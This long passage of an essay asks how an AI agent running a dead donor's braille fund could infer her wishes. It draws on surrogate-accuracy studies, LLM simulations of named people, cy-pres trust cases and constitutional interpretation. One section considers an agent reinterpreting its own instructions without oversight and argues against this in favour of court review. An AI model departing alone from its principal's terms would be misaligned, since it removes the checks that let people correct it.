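Here p₀ is the share of pairs who agreed, and pₑ is the share who would have agreed by chance if each group had said "yes" as often but no surrogate had known anything about their own patient. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the clot-dissolving drug, 97.5 per cent of patients and the same share of surrogates said "yes", so pₑ is 0.975² + 0.025², about 0.951. Kappa is then (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), about 0.18. This was the highest kappa in the study's four scenarios, and the lowest was slightly below zero.

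Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates with a simple rule. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they otherwise refuse it. It is based on surveys of Americans in general and uses no information about the individual. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both figures are above 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest. So on these questions, knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over the rule.

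The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review in which surrogates' median accuracy was 71 per cent, includes a 1994 study by Sulmasy in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, reports that such discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. If Ruth's niece is certain that her aunt would have wanted reading teachers, her certainty may show only that they once discussed it.

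### Predicting patients from similar people

The rule about coma and recovery was a first attempt at a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that uses the choices of similar people to estimate what a patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and credits the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their background, health, values and choices in imagined medical situations. A doctor could then enter an unconscious patient's details and learn, for example, that 90 per cent of similar people would refuse antibiotics in that condition.

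Critics object that such a prediction isn't based on the patient's own values. Two people of the same age, religion and education get the same answer even if one has spent her life arguing for the opposite. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes this as a threat to patients' autonomy. In reply, Earp and colleagues, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model further on material the patient has produced, such as social media posts. Their predictor resembles Schafer's system, but it learns from what people happened to leave behind instead of from questions asked for the purpose.

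According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, these predictions matter most when no treatment is medically best and the choice depends on how the patient weighs risks and benefits. A general rule is also least useful in those cases, because people divide more evenly. Ruth's agent is in a similar position. If it surveyed a thousand donors about what should happen to a fund like hers, and 70 per cent favoured sending the money abroad, it would have a reasonable starting estimate. But very few people leave $10 million for braille lessons, and those who do may not think like other donors.

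It is still uncertain whether a machine would predict patients' wishes better than their families do. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, research has yet to show whether AI does this worse than surrogates or equally well. However, researchers have tested, with thousands of people, whether language models can predict a named individual's survey answers.

### Simulating a named person

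The best-known test is Park, Zou and colleagues' *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, on subjects from their childhood to their views on policing. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Its predictions matched the person's actual answers 69 per cent of the time.

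Park and colleagues also asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later, and the participants gave the same answers only 81 per cent of the time. Nobody can be expected to predict a person's answers better than the person can repeat them, so the researchers divided the simulations' accuracy by the participants' consistency and reported that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.

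Dividing by people's own consistency is fair, but it flatters weak predictors. In November 2026, Park and colleagues revised the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In this version people repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question matched 59.3 per cent, so this rule, which knows nothing about anybody, would count as 75 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between the two figures a simulation covers:

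(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

The 72.8 per cent comes from simulations that had both the interview and the person's answers to other surveys. They covered two-thirds of the distance, far more than surrogates did on treatment choices. They also agreed more often with the real person (73 per cent) than with a simulation of a generic American that had no personal information (64 per cent). Simulations that had only a person's demographic details agreed more often with the generic simulation than with the person.

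In the same study, participants played five economic games for real payments, including one in which a player decides how much to give to a stranger. The simulations predicted their choices only about as well as assuming that everyone would make the average choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, that assumption was off by 0.28 on average, and the simulations were off by between 0.27 and 0.29. Adding the interviews and surveys didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money is at stake. Ruth's agent may therefore learn more from her past gifts than from her letters about generosity.

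Other studies of *digital twins*, models that imitate a particular person, have found larger errors. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing news. They scored each twin's answer by how close it came to the person's. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the twin is off by one step out of six and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734. Twins that had only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so the other answers added almost nothing to the score.

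Peng and colleagues also measured whether the twins could tell people apart, for instance by giving higher answers for those who really did answer higher. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged 0.20, where 1 means the twins ordered and spaced people perfectly and 0 means there was no relation. The full record did help by this measure, since demographic facts alone gave 0.145, but 0.20 is still low.

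Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) came closer to Ruth's situation in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* by predicting people's later answers from their earlier ones. Using a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly, they built a simulation of each person from answers given before 2023 and tested it on that person's answers from 2023. Without personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of answers exactly. With a profile of the person and their most relevant earlier answers, it matched 53.1 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best model they tried, matched 53.6 per cent.

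| Study | What it counted | No personal information | Fullest personal record | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 2026 version | Exact matches | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Jia and colleagues (GPT-5.4) | Exact matches with later answers | 47.8% | 53.1% | – |
| Peng and colleagues | Closeness of answers | 73.4% | 74.8% | – |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, but the gains from personal information are uneven. One likely reason is that some questions were further than others from anything the person had said on record. Park and colleagues found that participants had directly answered about one survey question in ten during their interviews, and had given some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about things their participants had never discussed. Improvements in the models may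 be a smaller part of the explanation. Using the interviews alone, Park and colleagues' simulations matched 69 per cent of answers in 2024 and 69.4 per cent in 2026, although small changes in the scoring make the comparison rough.

The simulations in the Dutch study also did best on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way and on people with common patterns of answers. They did worse on subjective questions and unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality from people's writing, likewise found that a low average error often meant only that the model's predictions were close to what is typical. An agent could therefore have an excellent record over thousands of donors and still be wrong about Ruth.

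Ruth could have improved her agent's chances by leaving the right kind of record. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used models to simulate how 500 members of a German panel answered 183 questions that the models had not seen. The best simulations scored 78.8 per cent for closeness, and the best correlation was 0.59. When the models had the fullest record, they were more accurate with a person's past answers than with a summary of what the person was like. So Ruth's letters and cheque stubs may well help her agent more than an essay about her philosophy of giving. She might not need to leave much, either. When Park and colleagues deleted four-fifths of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

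### How far people move

All these tests involve living people, and most cover a few weeks or a year or two. To predict the wishes of the older Ruth, who lives through another thirty years, the agent also needs to know how much people change.

Many people who change their answer over a short period haven't changed their mind. Someone who answers differently after two weeks may have misread the question or never had a firm opinion. For *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,034 American adults about their finances and the economy three times between September and November 2026. Depending on the question, 68 to 85 per cent gave the same answer four weeks later, and on questions with three options, fewer than 4 per cent switched to the opposite answer.

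The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey looked at longer periods in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They used General Social Survey panels that had interviewed the same people three times over four years. They tested whether people who changed an answer between the first and second interviews tended to keep the new answer at the third, as expected if people keep updating their views, or to drift back, as expected if they have settled dispositions. Settled dispositions better explained the answers on most of the 183 attitudes and behaviours studied. Lasting change did occur, somewhat more often among the young and on prominent public issues.

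This suggests that a woman of 75 would probably have kept most of her opinions for a few more years. Medical choices may be less settled. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably.

Thirty years is much harder, because small rates of change add up. Suppose Ruth has to choose between two options, and each year there is a probability r that she switches for good reasons or bad. The probability that she holds her original view after n years is

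(1 + (1 − 2r)ⁿ) / 2

If r is 1 per cent, the probability that Ruth holds the same view is 96 per cent after four years and 77 per cent after thirty. If r is 2 per cent, it is 92 per cent after four years and 65 per cent after thirty. These two rates would be hard to tell apart in a four-year survey, because so many answers change by accident, yet they make a large difference by 2060. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to change every year. If most people never change and a few change often, as we would expect if people have settled dispositions, predictions might lose less accuracy over thirty years, but the agent would need to know which kind of person Ruth was.

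These errors then combine with the agent's errors about who Ruth was in 2030. Suppose it has a 75 per cent chance of being right about her view at that time and r is 2 per cent. It will be right about the older Ruth if it was right in 2030 and she kept her view, or if it was wrong and she switched:

0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57

That is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

An agent could do better if it could predict who will change and in which direction. Lin and colleagues tested a system that used the first survey and later public news to predict how groups would move apart during the 2026 midterm elections and a fall in share prices. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.93 for 14 pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, but only 0.089 for individuals, after allowing for where each person started. The individual predictions were better than chance,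 but they accounted for less than 1 per cent of the differences in how people moved. So Ruth's agent may be able to predict how retired women in her town changed their views of disability between 2030 and 2060, but have almost no ability to predict whether she would have changed with them.

Information about a person's later life seems to help. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, simulated 100 members of a British panel and kept updating each simulation with events from that person's life. The simulated answers changed in a pattern closer to the real one than those of simulations with fixed profiles did, though for one of the three models the difference could have been chance. The study compared whole groups, so it doesn't show that the method can predict which individuals will change. The method also can't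 help with Ruth, because she has no life events after 2030.

### Models that know only the past

Predicting what the briefed Ruth would want avoids most of these problems. But an agent working in 2060 will probably run on a model trained on text written long after her death, so it may attribute opinions to her that she never held.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested how well modern models imitate an earlier period. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was written, mostly dated the results to the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help. Training a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on about 200 questions and answers from the period helped a good deal. Experts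 who saw one real answer and three from different models picked the real one 56 per cent of the time and this version's 30 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 25 per cent for each answer.

Style is easier to check than attitudes. In another of their tests, experts judged whether answers were plausible for a writer in 1914, and they often had to do research first. One expert asked how ethnocentric an answer had to be to fit 1914. In 2060 Ruth's niece would have the same trouble judging whether an opinion about disabled children was typical of 2030, and more trouble judging whether it was typical of her aunt.

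Another approach is to train a model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English published before 1931. It is one of several such "vintage" models, including Ranke-4B. Some later information, including facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, got into talkie through documents with wrong dates or modern introductions. Training it to hold a conversation added more modern influence, because the developers used one modern model to judge its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version wrote in the bulleted lists typical of today's chatbots.

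For Ruth, somebody could store a model from 2030, which would have no such leaks. But to play the briefed Ruth, it would also have to understand the facts of 2060 that the agent explained, and vintage models aren't yet good at learning about unfamiliar things. Levine and colleagues showed their model examples of computer programs, which nobody had written before 1931, and asked for new ones. It produced only single-line programs and small changes to the examples. Results improved slowly with model size, so a model from 2030, which would be far more capable to begin with, might handle facts about eye implants much better. It would still reflect mainly what people in general wrote in 2030, so Ruth's own views would have to come from her papers.

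### Where testing stops

Researchers can measure the accuracy of surrogates, twins and simulations only by comparing their predictions with the person's own answers. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that even for patients this is a compromise. Researchers can't learn what patients want once those patients can't speak, so they ask people who still can about hypothetical illnesses. After 2030, Ruth could no longer check her agent's answers, and nobody else could check them for her.

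If Ruth was 75 in 2030 and had kept her letters from 2000, she could have done better by running a thirty-year version of the Dutch study. She could have had a system read only those letters, told it what had happened since, and asked it to predict her current opinions. The test would include questions she couldn't have imagined at 45, such as whether to leave an AI agent in charge of $10 million, and it would show how much accuracy the system lost over three decades. The system would need to know nothing about attitudes after 2000, which the experience with talkie suggests is hard to arrange. The test would also measure how Ruth changed between 45 and 75, when she may have had children, changed jobs and lost her parents. That is weak evidence about how she would have changed between 75 and 105.

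Ruth could test the system mostly on questions that somebody had thought to ask by 2030. Suppose it got 90 per cent of them right. In 2060 the agent could still quote that figure, but it would cover only questions about braille primers, teachers and the talking machines of Ruth's time. Nobody would know whether the system was as accurate at predicting her wishes for a child who sees through a camera wired to the brain.

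## When trust law lets a trustee depart from the words

For centuries, judges have ruled on outdated gifts from donors they could no longer consult. They start from the terms as written. In *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867), a leading American case known as *Jackson v. Phillips*, the highest court of Massachusetts explained that a court may not change a charitable gift for reasons of "policy or convenience" if trustees can carry it out as the donor directed. So a trustee who has merely thought of a better use for the money must keep to the terms. Two doctrines define when a court may change them.

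*Cy-près*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", lets a court redirect a charitable gift when trustees can no longer sensibly carry out its purpose. *Deviation* mainly lets a court change the means when circumstances the settlor did not anticipate interfere with carrying out the gift. Ruth's agent would need cy-près to hire reading teachers for dyslexic children. It would need only deviation if Ruth had told it to buy primers from a particular publisher that had since closed.

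### The exact tests

Many American states have adopted their own versions of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute. The code's cy-près section, as enacted in the Montana Legislature's *Montana Code Annotated 2023* (2023), applies when a particular charitable purpose becomes "unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful". Except where certain clauses in the trust's terms apply, the trust then survives and the property does not return to the settlor's heirs. The court may redirect the property "in a manner consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes".

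The older rule was harder to satisfy. *Beyond Donor Intent* explains that whoever asked for cy-près also had to prove that the donor had a *general charitable intent*, meaning that she would have preferred the gift to continue in a new form once its original purpose became obsolete. Without that proof, the money usually went to her estate. The Code instead presumes this intent. Lopez's *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* calls the new section the most important revision of the doctrine since the nineteenth century.

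The Maine Legislature's *Maine Uniform Trust Code* (2003) allows a court to modify or end a trust if, "because of circumstances not anticipated by the settlor", doing so will further the trust's purposes. Where practicable, the change must follow "the settlor's probable intention". The *2023 Indiana Code* keeps a stricter test from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* (1959). Under that test, a court can depart from a term only if the settlor neither knew of nor anticipated the circumstances and obeying the term would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes. Suppose Ruth had required the lessons to be held in a schoolroom, and children turned out to learn slightly faster at home. A court in Maine could move the lessons, but one in Indiana probably could not, because lessons in a schoolroom still work.

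English law has two steps. The *Charities Act 2011* first lists the occasions for cy-près. One is that the original purposes can use only part of the property, which describes the braille fund exactly. (An American lawyer would have to argue that the arrangement is "wasteful", and *Restricted Charitable Gifts* suggests that this may cover an endowment that yields far more than its purpose needs.) Then, under section 67 of the Act, the court or the Charity Commission, the national regulator, chooses new purposes with regard to three matters:

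- the spirit of the original gift
- the desirability of purposes close to the original ones
- the need for purposes that are "suitable and effective" in current social and economic circumstances.

In all these systems, the literal reading governs until a specific problem arises. A court then mostly reconstructs the settlor's intent by asking about her purposes or the spirit of her gift. Under "probable intention", it also considers a counterfactual, roughly what the briefed Ruth would have provided. The English requirement that the new purposes suit current circumstances protects the public, regardless of what the donor would have thought. Courts applying these tests don't ask what the older Ruth would want.

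### A gift to end slavery

Francis Jackson of Boston died in 1861. He left $10,000 to a board of trustees for books, newspapers, speeches and other means to create "a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery", and another $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. His relatives contested the will. While the case was pending, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the United States, which strengthened their case. They argued that Jackson had wanted to free the slaves, not to educate, feed or clothe them, and that since the slaves were now free, the money should go to the family.

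The court found evidence against them in the will. Jackson had hoped that his trustees would become a permanent organisation and attract donations from "the friends of the slave". He had asked the trustees of a separate gift for women's rights to continue until women had equal rights, so he knew how to set an end point, but he set none for the gift against slavery. His gift to fugitives showed that he wanted to help the people themselves as well as change public opinion. The court concluded that his ultimate aim was to better the condition of black Americans, and that abolition had not fully achieved it.

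This is evidence of what Jackson wanted. If he had asked the trustees to disband on the day of emancipation, the heirs would have had a much stronger case. But the court also reasoned that people will need to learn justice and humanity as long as selfishness exists. That reasoning would justify continuing almost any moral campaign forever, and it has little to do with Jackson's wishes.

The court then had to decide where the money should go, and it asked a *master*, an official who investigates and proposes a plan. Four of the seven active trustees wanted to give part of the larger fund to an anti-slavery weekly that sold at most 3,000 copies. The master thought the paper would now do little for the freed people. He recommended giving everything to an organisation that ran schools for them, because educating newly freed people was the nearest thing to freeing slaves. The court agreed. *Attorney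 General v. Garrison* reports that four trustees, including Jackson's brother Edmund, still held that no more than $5,000 should go to the schools. Jackson had chosen these trustees himself and told them to spend the money at their discretion, "without any responsibility to any one". The court therefore overruled people who had known him well about what came closest to his wishes.

Some of the older English cases the court relied on are even closer to Ruth's. Queen Elizabeth I founded a hospital for forty lepers. When leprosy had almost died out and only three members remained, a court turned it into a general infirmary that gave lepers preference. In 1723 Thomas Betton left half the income of a fund to free British slaves in Turkey and Barbary (the coast of North Africa), and forbade any other use of it. For a century hardly any such slaves turned up, and the income accumulated. One judge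 would have given the money to the will's other causes, which were schools and poor members of Betton's trade company, all in London. The Lord Chancellor overruled him and sent it to charity schools throughout England and Wales, because Betton had not limited this part of his gift to people in London.

Lady Mico's gift of 1670 was nearly the same as Betton's, but she left her £1,000 to free "poor slaves" without saying where. By the 1830s the fund had grown a hundredfold, and a court spent it on schools for newly freed people in the British colonies. Betton's money could not go there, because he had named Turkey and Barbary.

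A judge who followed the hospital case might keep Ruth's $380,000 in her town and use it to help other disabled children there, with priority for blind children. Betton's case would support sending it elsewhere, since his money went to places he never mentioned. Both results count as "near" to the original gift, and choosing between them means deciding how broadly to describe her purpose.

### A newspaper nobody was to sell

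Joseph Pulitzer, the publisher of the *New York World*, died in 1911 and left his newspaper shares in trust for his family. He let his trustees sell the shares in his St. Louis company but forbade them to sell those in the company that published the *World* "under any circumstances whatever". He also charged his sons and descendants with "preserving, perfecting and perpetuating" the paper, which he had run "from motives higher than mere gain". In 1930 the company's three New York newspapers lost nearly $2 million, and its reserves could keep them going for about three more months. The trustees asked for permission to sell.

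A New York probate judge named Foley let the trustees sell Pulitzer's newspapers in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* (1931). He wrote that Pulitzer's "dominant purpose" must have been a fair income for his children and an undamaged fortune for his grandchildren. Foley reasoned that a man of such business ability could not have meant the papers to continue, out of "mere vanity", until the asset was gone. The New York Surrogate's Court noted in a later ruling on the same estate that a higher court had upheld the decision.

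Foley offered little evidence for this dominant purpose, and Pulitzer's remark about "mere gain" counts against it. Foley found some support in another document, from 1910, suggesting that Pulitzer would accept a sale in certain emergencies. But he based his decision on what he called "broader grounds", a court's power to protect the beneficiaries of a trust from serious loss, so even a letter from Pulitzer asking his sons to keep running the *World* until its last dollar was gone might not have changed the result.

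The figures are a better justification for the decision. With three months of reserves left, banning the sale would have cost the family its money without preserving the newspaper as Pulitzer had asked. But the same argument is also a reason to look for a buyer who would keep the *World* alive, and veteran employees of the papers had made an offer. Foley's court had no power over the company's contracts, so he left the choice of buyer to its directors, and nobody had to show that the sale came as near as possible to Pulitzer's wishes.

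### A park for white people only

Augustus Bacon, a US senator from Georgia, made a will in 1911 that left land to the city of Macon for a park open only to white people. In 1966 the US Supreme Court held that the park could not remain segregated. That ruling applied however Bacon's will was read, just as no letter from Francis Palmer could have made a court let his murderer inherit. The Georgia courts then had to decide whether to remove the racial restriction and keep the park, or let the trust fail and give the land to Bacon's heirs.

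The Georgia courts let the trust fail. At the time, cy-près did not apply if the donor would "presumably" have preferred the whole trust to fail rather than lose its particular purpose. Bacon had written that the races should be "forever separate" and should not share recreation grounds, and that the land should never be put to any other use. The trial court found that segregation was an essential and inseparable part of his plan. In *Evans v. Abney* (1970), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this as a fair reading under Georgia law and held that closing the park did not violate the Constitution.

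Bacon's words are strong evidence that he wanted a segregated park, but weaker evidence of what he would have chosen if he couldn't have one. Georgia's highest court said he had apparently not considered that the trust might fail. In 1911 the same park could give the city a place for recreation and keep the races apart, so he never had to rank the two aims.

Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that keeping the land in public use would fulfil more of Bacon's wishes than giving it to the heirs. Bacon had forbidden anyone to sell it, and even in private hands it would not stay segregated, since any theatre or restaurant built there would have to admit black customers. Both sides were guessing what Bacon would have wanted, but the majority could quote his specific objection to shared recreation grounds, which was the point in dispute. The park is now a strip mall, according to the Equal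 Justice Initiative, a civil rights organisation.

Under Montana's current rule, an unlawful purpose doesn't by itself end a trust. If that rule had governed the will, the heirs would probably have received nothing. The evidence about Bacon would be the same, but the rule changes the outcome when that evidence doesn't settle the question.

### What an agent lacks when it judges alone

In each case a court decided, rather than the trustees. The heirs in *Jackson v. Phillips* had good reason to look for signs that Jackson's purpose was finished, and the court brought in the state's attorney general, who represents the public's interest in charities. In Georgia, black residents and the attorney general argued for keeping the park open, against Bacon's heirs. The Pulitzer case was more one-sided. The trustees were his three sons, who also owned shares in the company, and the adult beneficiaries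 wanted the same result as the trustees. The court had two guardians represent the fourteen children with an interest in the trust, but Foley's opinion mentions nobody whose job was to argue for Pulitzer's wish to preserve the paper. This may be partly why Foley could attribute a purpose to Pulitzer on so little evidence.

A trustee who is unsure can get instructions from a court even when nobody is in dispute, according to the Uniform Trust Code's official comments, which appear in the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 678, L.D. 921*. The court can also appoint somebody to investigate the facts or to represent people who cannot speak for themselves, such as those not yet born. Under the *Restatement*, a trustee may depart from the terms before seeking approval only in an emergency that leaves no chance to ask, and idle money in a bank does not qualify.

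If Ruth's agent reinterpreted its own instructions, it alone would search for the evidence, argue the case and decide it. Nobody else would have a motive to find a letter it had overlooked. If the company that runs the agent earned fees on unspent money, nobody would point out the conflict of interest. A second copy of the same model would help little, because it would tend to make the same mistakes. There would also be no appeal court to correct the agent, whereas higher judges twice reversed decisions about Betton's fund.

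Courts are slow and expensive, and a judge may know far less about Ruth than an agent that has read every letter she wrote. That knowledge makes the agent a good witness. It could have the human or company serving as trustee request a ruling, and give the court all the evidence, including the best case for leaving the money alone. The attorney general could then challenge the agent's account.

### How sure is sure enough

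The agent still has to decide when to propose a departure, and a court has to decide when to allow one. Let p be the probability that departing from the words is right, meaning that it serves what Ruth meant. Compared with obeying the words, departing gains G if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. Its expected value is

pG − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if

p > L / (G + L)

The threshold is 0.5 if a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, and 0.75 if the harm would be three times the good. This formula helps explain the law's caution, though it isn't a legal test. Requirements such as "wasteful" or "substantially impair" exclude cases where G is small. In Pulitzer's case, obeying the ban would have lost both the money and the newspaper, so G was large and the judge could act with less certainty about what Pulitzer wanted.

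Suppose Ruth's agent wants to spend the idle $380,000 a year on teaching braille in other places. From her letters, it estimates a probability of 0.7 that she named her own town only because she knew its children. If the agent is wrong, her town loses money she meant it to have, and future donors have less reason to trust such agents, so assume that L is three times G. The agent then needs a probability of at least 0.75. Its estimate is too low, so it should not give the money away permanently, for example by transferring the $9.5 million of capital that produces it. A guess about an older Ruth, which may be barely better than a coin toss, would fall much further short.

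Yearly grants that the agent can stop would change the calculation. If a year of correct spending does 1 unit of good and a year of mistaken spending does 3 units of harm, the permanent transfer gains 30 or loses 90 over thirty years. Yearly grants also gain 30 if the agent is right, but lose only 15 if it is wrong and someone discovers the mistake after five years. The threshold then falls to 15/45, or about 0.33, well below the agent's 0.7.

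The threshold depends heavily on whether somebody can discover the mistake. Ruth will never complain, so it has to be discovered through a new letter, an objection from her niece or a review by the court. If there is only a one-half chance of discovering it after five years, and the grants otherwise run for the full thirty, the expected loss is 52.5 and the threshold is about 0.64. If nobody could ever find the mistake, the threshold would be 0.75 again. Spending less each year wouldn't by itself lower the threshold, because a grant of $38,000 cuts both the possible gain and the possible loss to a tenth.

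Banking the money also does harm. After thirty years the agent would have set aside $11.4 million before interest, and the children who might have learned braille would have grown up without learning it. Waiting some months for a court's decision does little harm by comparison.

An independent decider can also raise p. Suppose the evidence starts out evenly balanced, the agent judges such questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and so does a reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If both favour departing, the probability that they are right is

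0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

That is above 0.75, so their agreement would justify even the permanent transfer, though yearly grants would still risk less. If they disagree, the probability drops to 0.5, and the agent should ask for no more than a short trial that somebody will check. If the reviewer always copies the agent, the probability stays at 0.7.

All these results depend on the ratio of L to G, and an agent allowed to choose that ratio can justify almost any departure by claiming that mistakes do little harm. Ruth could have set the ratio herself. If she had written in 2030 that misspending a dollar was three times as bad as leaving a dollar idle, that would have fixed how sure her agent had to be before departing from her words, and a court could hold the agent to it.

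## What the dispute over old constitutions shows

Judges who apply an old constitution have much the same problem as Ruth's agent, because the people who wrote the text are dead and never imagined many of the cases that now arise. Lawyers in the United States have argued about this for decades, because their Constitution dates from 1787 and is very hard to amend. *Originalists* think its meaning became fixed when the country adopted it, and that this meaning binds judges today. *Living constitutionalists* think constitutional law may properly change as circumstances and values do. Some of the arguments in this dispute would apply to any old instruction, but others depend on facts about governments that aren't true of one woman and her money.

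### Fixed meaning

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum writes in *Originalism Versus Living Constitutionalism* (2019) that almost all originalists share two claims. The first, which he calls the Fixation Thesis, is that the meaning of each part of the constitutional text was fixed when that part was drafted and ratified. The second, the Constraint Principle, is that judges and officials must at least act consistently with that meaning. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, for example by agreeing that "domestic Violence" meant riots and uprisings in 1787 but denying that this meaning should bind anyone now.

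Originalists used to look for the intentions of the framers, the men who drafted the Constitution. Since the mid-1980s most have looked instead for original public meaning, what the words conveyed to the public at the time. Solum knows of no originalist today who tries to answer questions like "What would Madison do?", though some still study what the drafters intended to communicate. One reason for the change is that the framers were dozens of people who disagreed with one another. Another is that the ratifying conventions voted on the Constitution's text, not on the framers' private hopes for it.

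Neither reason applies to Ruth. She was one person, and nobody had to vote on her instruction before it took effect. If a letter shows that she meant something unusual by "blind", no voter has been misled. The older kind of originalism, which most constitutional lawyers have abandoned, therefore suits her better because it reconstructs intent. The kind that replaced it is closer to a literal reading in the language of 2030.

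Solum points out that even when an old text's meaning is fixed, new facts can call for new legal rules under it, as the internet did for freedom of speech. Many phrases are also too vague to settle every case. The rule that each state has two senators leaves nothing to decide, but "the freedom of speech" rules out some laws and leaves the status of others open. Solum therefore distinguishes *interpretation* (finding out what the text means) from *construction* (deciding what legal effect to give it). Construction is mechanical in an easy case. When the meaning doesn't settle the case, judges are in what he calls the construction zone and have to make a rule.

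Solum suggests that judges needn't make whatever rule they like, and could defer to elected bodies or choose the rule that best serves the provision's original function. Some originalists think judges would rarely face this choice, because the interpretive methods of the founding era would settle nearly every question. Such methods seem unlikely to settle whether the girl with the implant counts as blind, which Ruth's sentence leaves open. If the agent admits her to the lessons, it should record that it made a rule, not that it discovered what "blind" meant.

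### Growth within limits

Living constitutionalism covers very different theories, of which Solum counts eleven. They agree that constitutional practice can and should change with circumstances and values. Solum proposes that a theory should also have to reject fixation or constraint to qualify as living constitutionalism. One version accepts that the text binds judges but gives the words their present meaning, much as Schauer suggests.

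The law professor David Strauss gave a better-known version in *The Living Constitution* (2010). He thinks American constitutional law grows mainly like the common law, which English and American judges built up case by case without a founding text. A judge follows earlier decisions where they are clear and, where they aren't, also considers which result would be fairer or wiser. Strauss argues that twentieth-century judges created most of the modern protection for free speech this way. The Supreme Court's 1954 decision against segregated schools likewise followed a series of rulings against individual segregated universities. Strauss considers this the humbler method, because each judge adds a little to what many others have already tested. He still thinks the text matters, especially where people need a settled answer more than the best one, as with the length of a president's term.

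Canadian courts express the same idea by comparing the constitution to a living tree. The statute that created Canada in 1867 provided for appointing "qualified Persons" to the Senate. Women could not vote or hold public office in 1867, and in 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the phrase excluded them. Five women from Alberta appealed to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, and won the next year. Lord Sankey wrote that the statute had planted "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". In 2004 Canada's Supreme Court relied on the comparison when it advised that Parliament could open marriage to same-sex couples, although people in 1867 had understood marriage as the union of a man and a woman.

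An originalist could accept the result of the 1929 case without relying on the "living tree" doctrine. "Persons" already covered both sexes in 1867, so the drafters may have expected senators to be men without writing that into law, like the American legislators who expected jurors to be men. The marriage case is harder to explain this way, because in 1867 "marriage" arguably meant only the union of a man and a woman.

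Living constitutionalism gives authority to later judges and the society they serve. It differs from the present-wish reading because neither Strauss nor Sankey asked what the framers would want if they were alive today. An agent that treated Ruth's sentence as a living tree would let the judgment of people in 2060 determine how her money is used. That might produce good results, but it isn't a way to find out what Ruth would want.

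### The lawmakers who voted and the ones in office

When judges interpret an ordinary statute, they can serve either the legislature that passed it or the one now in office. In *Judges as Honest Agents*, Easterbrook (2010) argues that they must serve the one that passed it, even if they are convinced that the present one would change it. One reason is that a bill becomes law only through set procedures, so a guess about how legislators would vote has no authority. Another is that legislators pass laws as packages, in which each side accepts things it dislikes, so nobody can tell what they would do about one issue alone.

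Easterbrook's third reason is that judges are bad at guessing what Congress would do. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that only direct buyers could sue under federal law over price-fixing. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, predicted that Congress would soon let indirect buyers sue too, but 33 years later it still hadn't. Easterbrook suspects that when a judge feels sure Congress would enact something, it is usually because the judge favours it himself.

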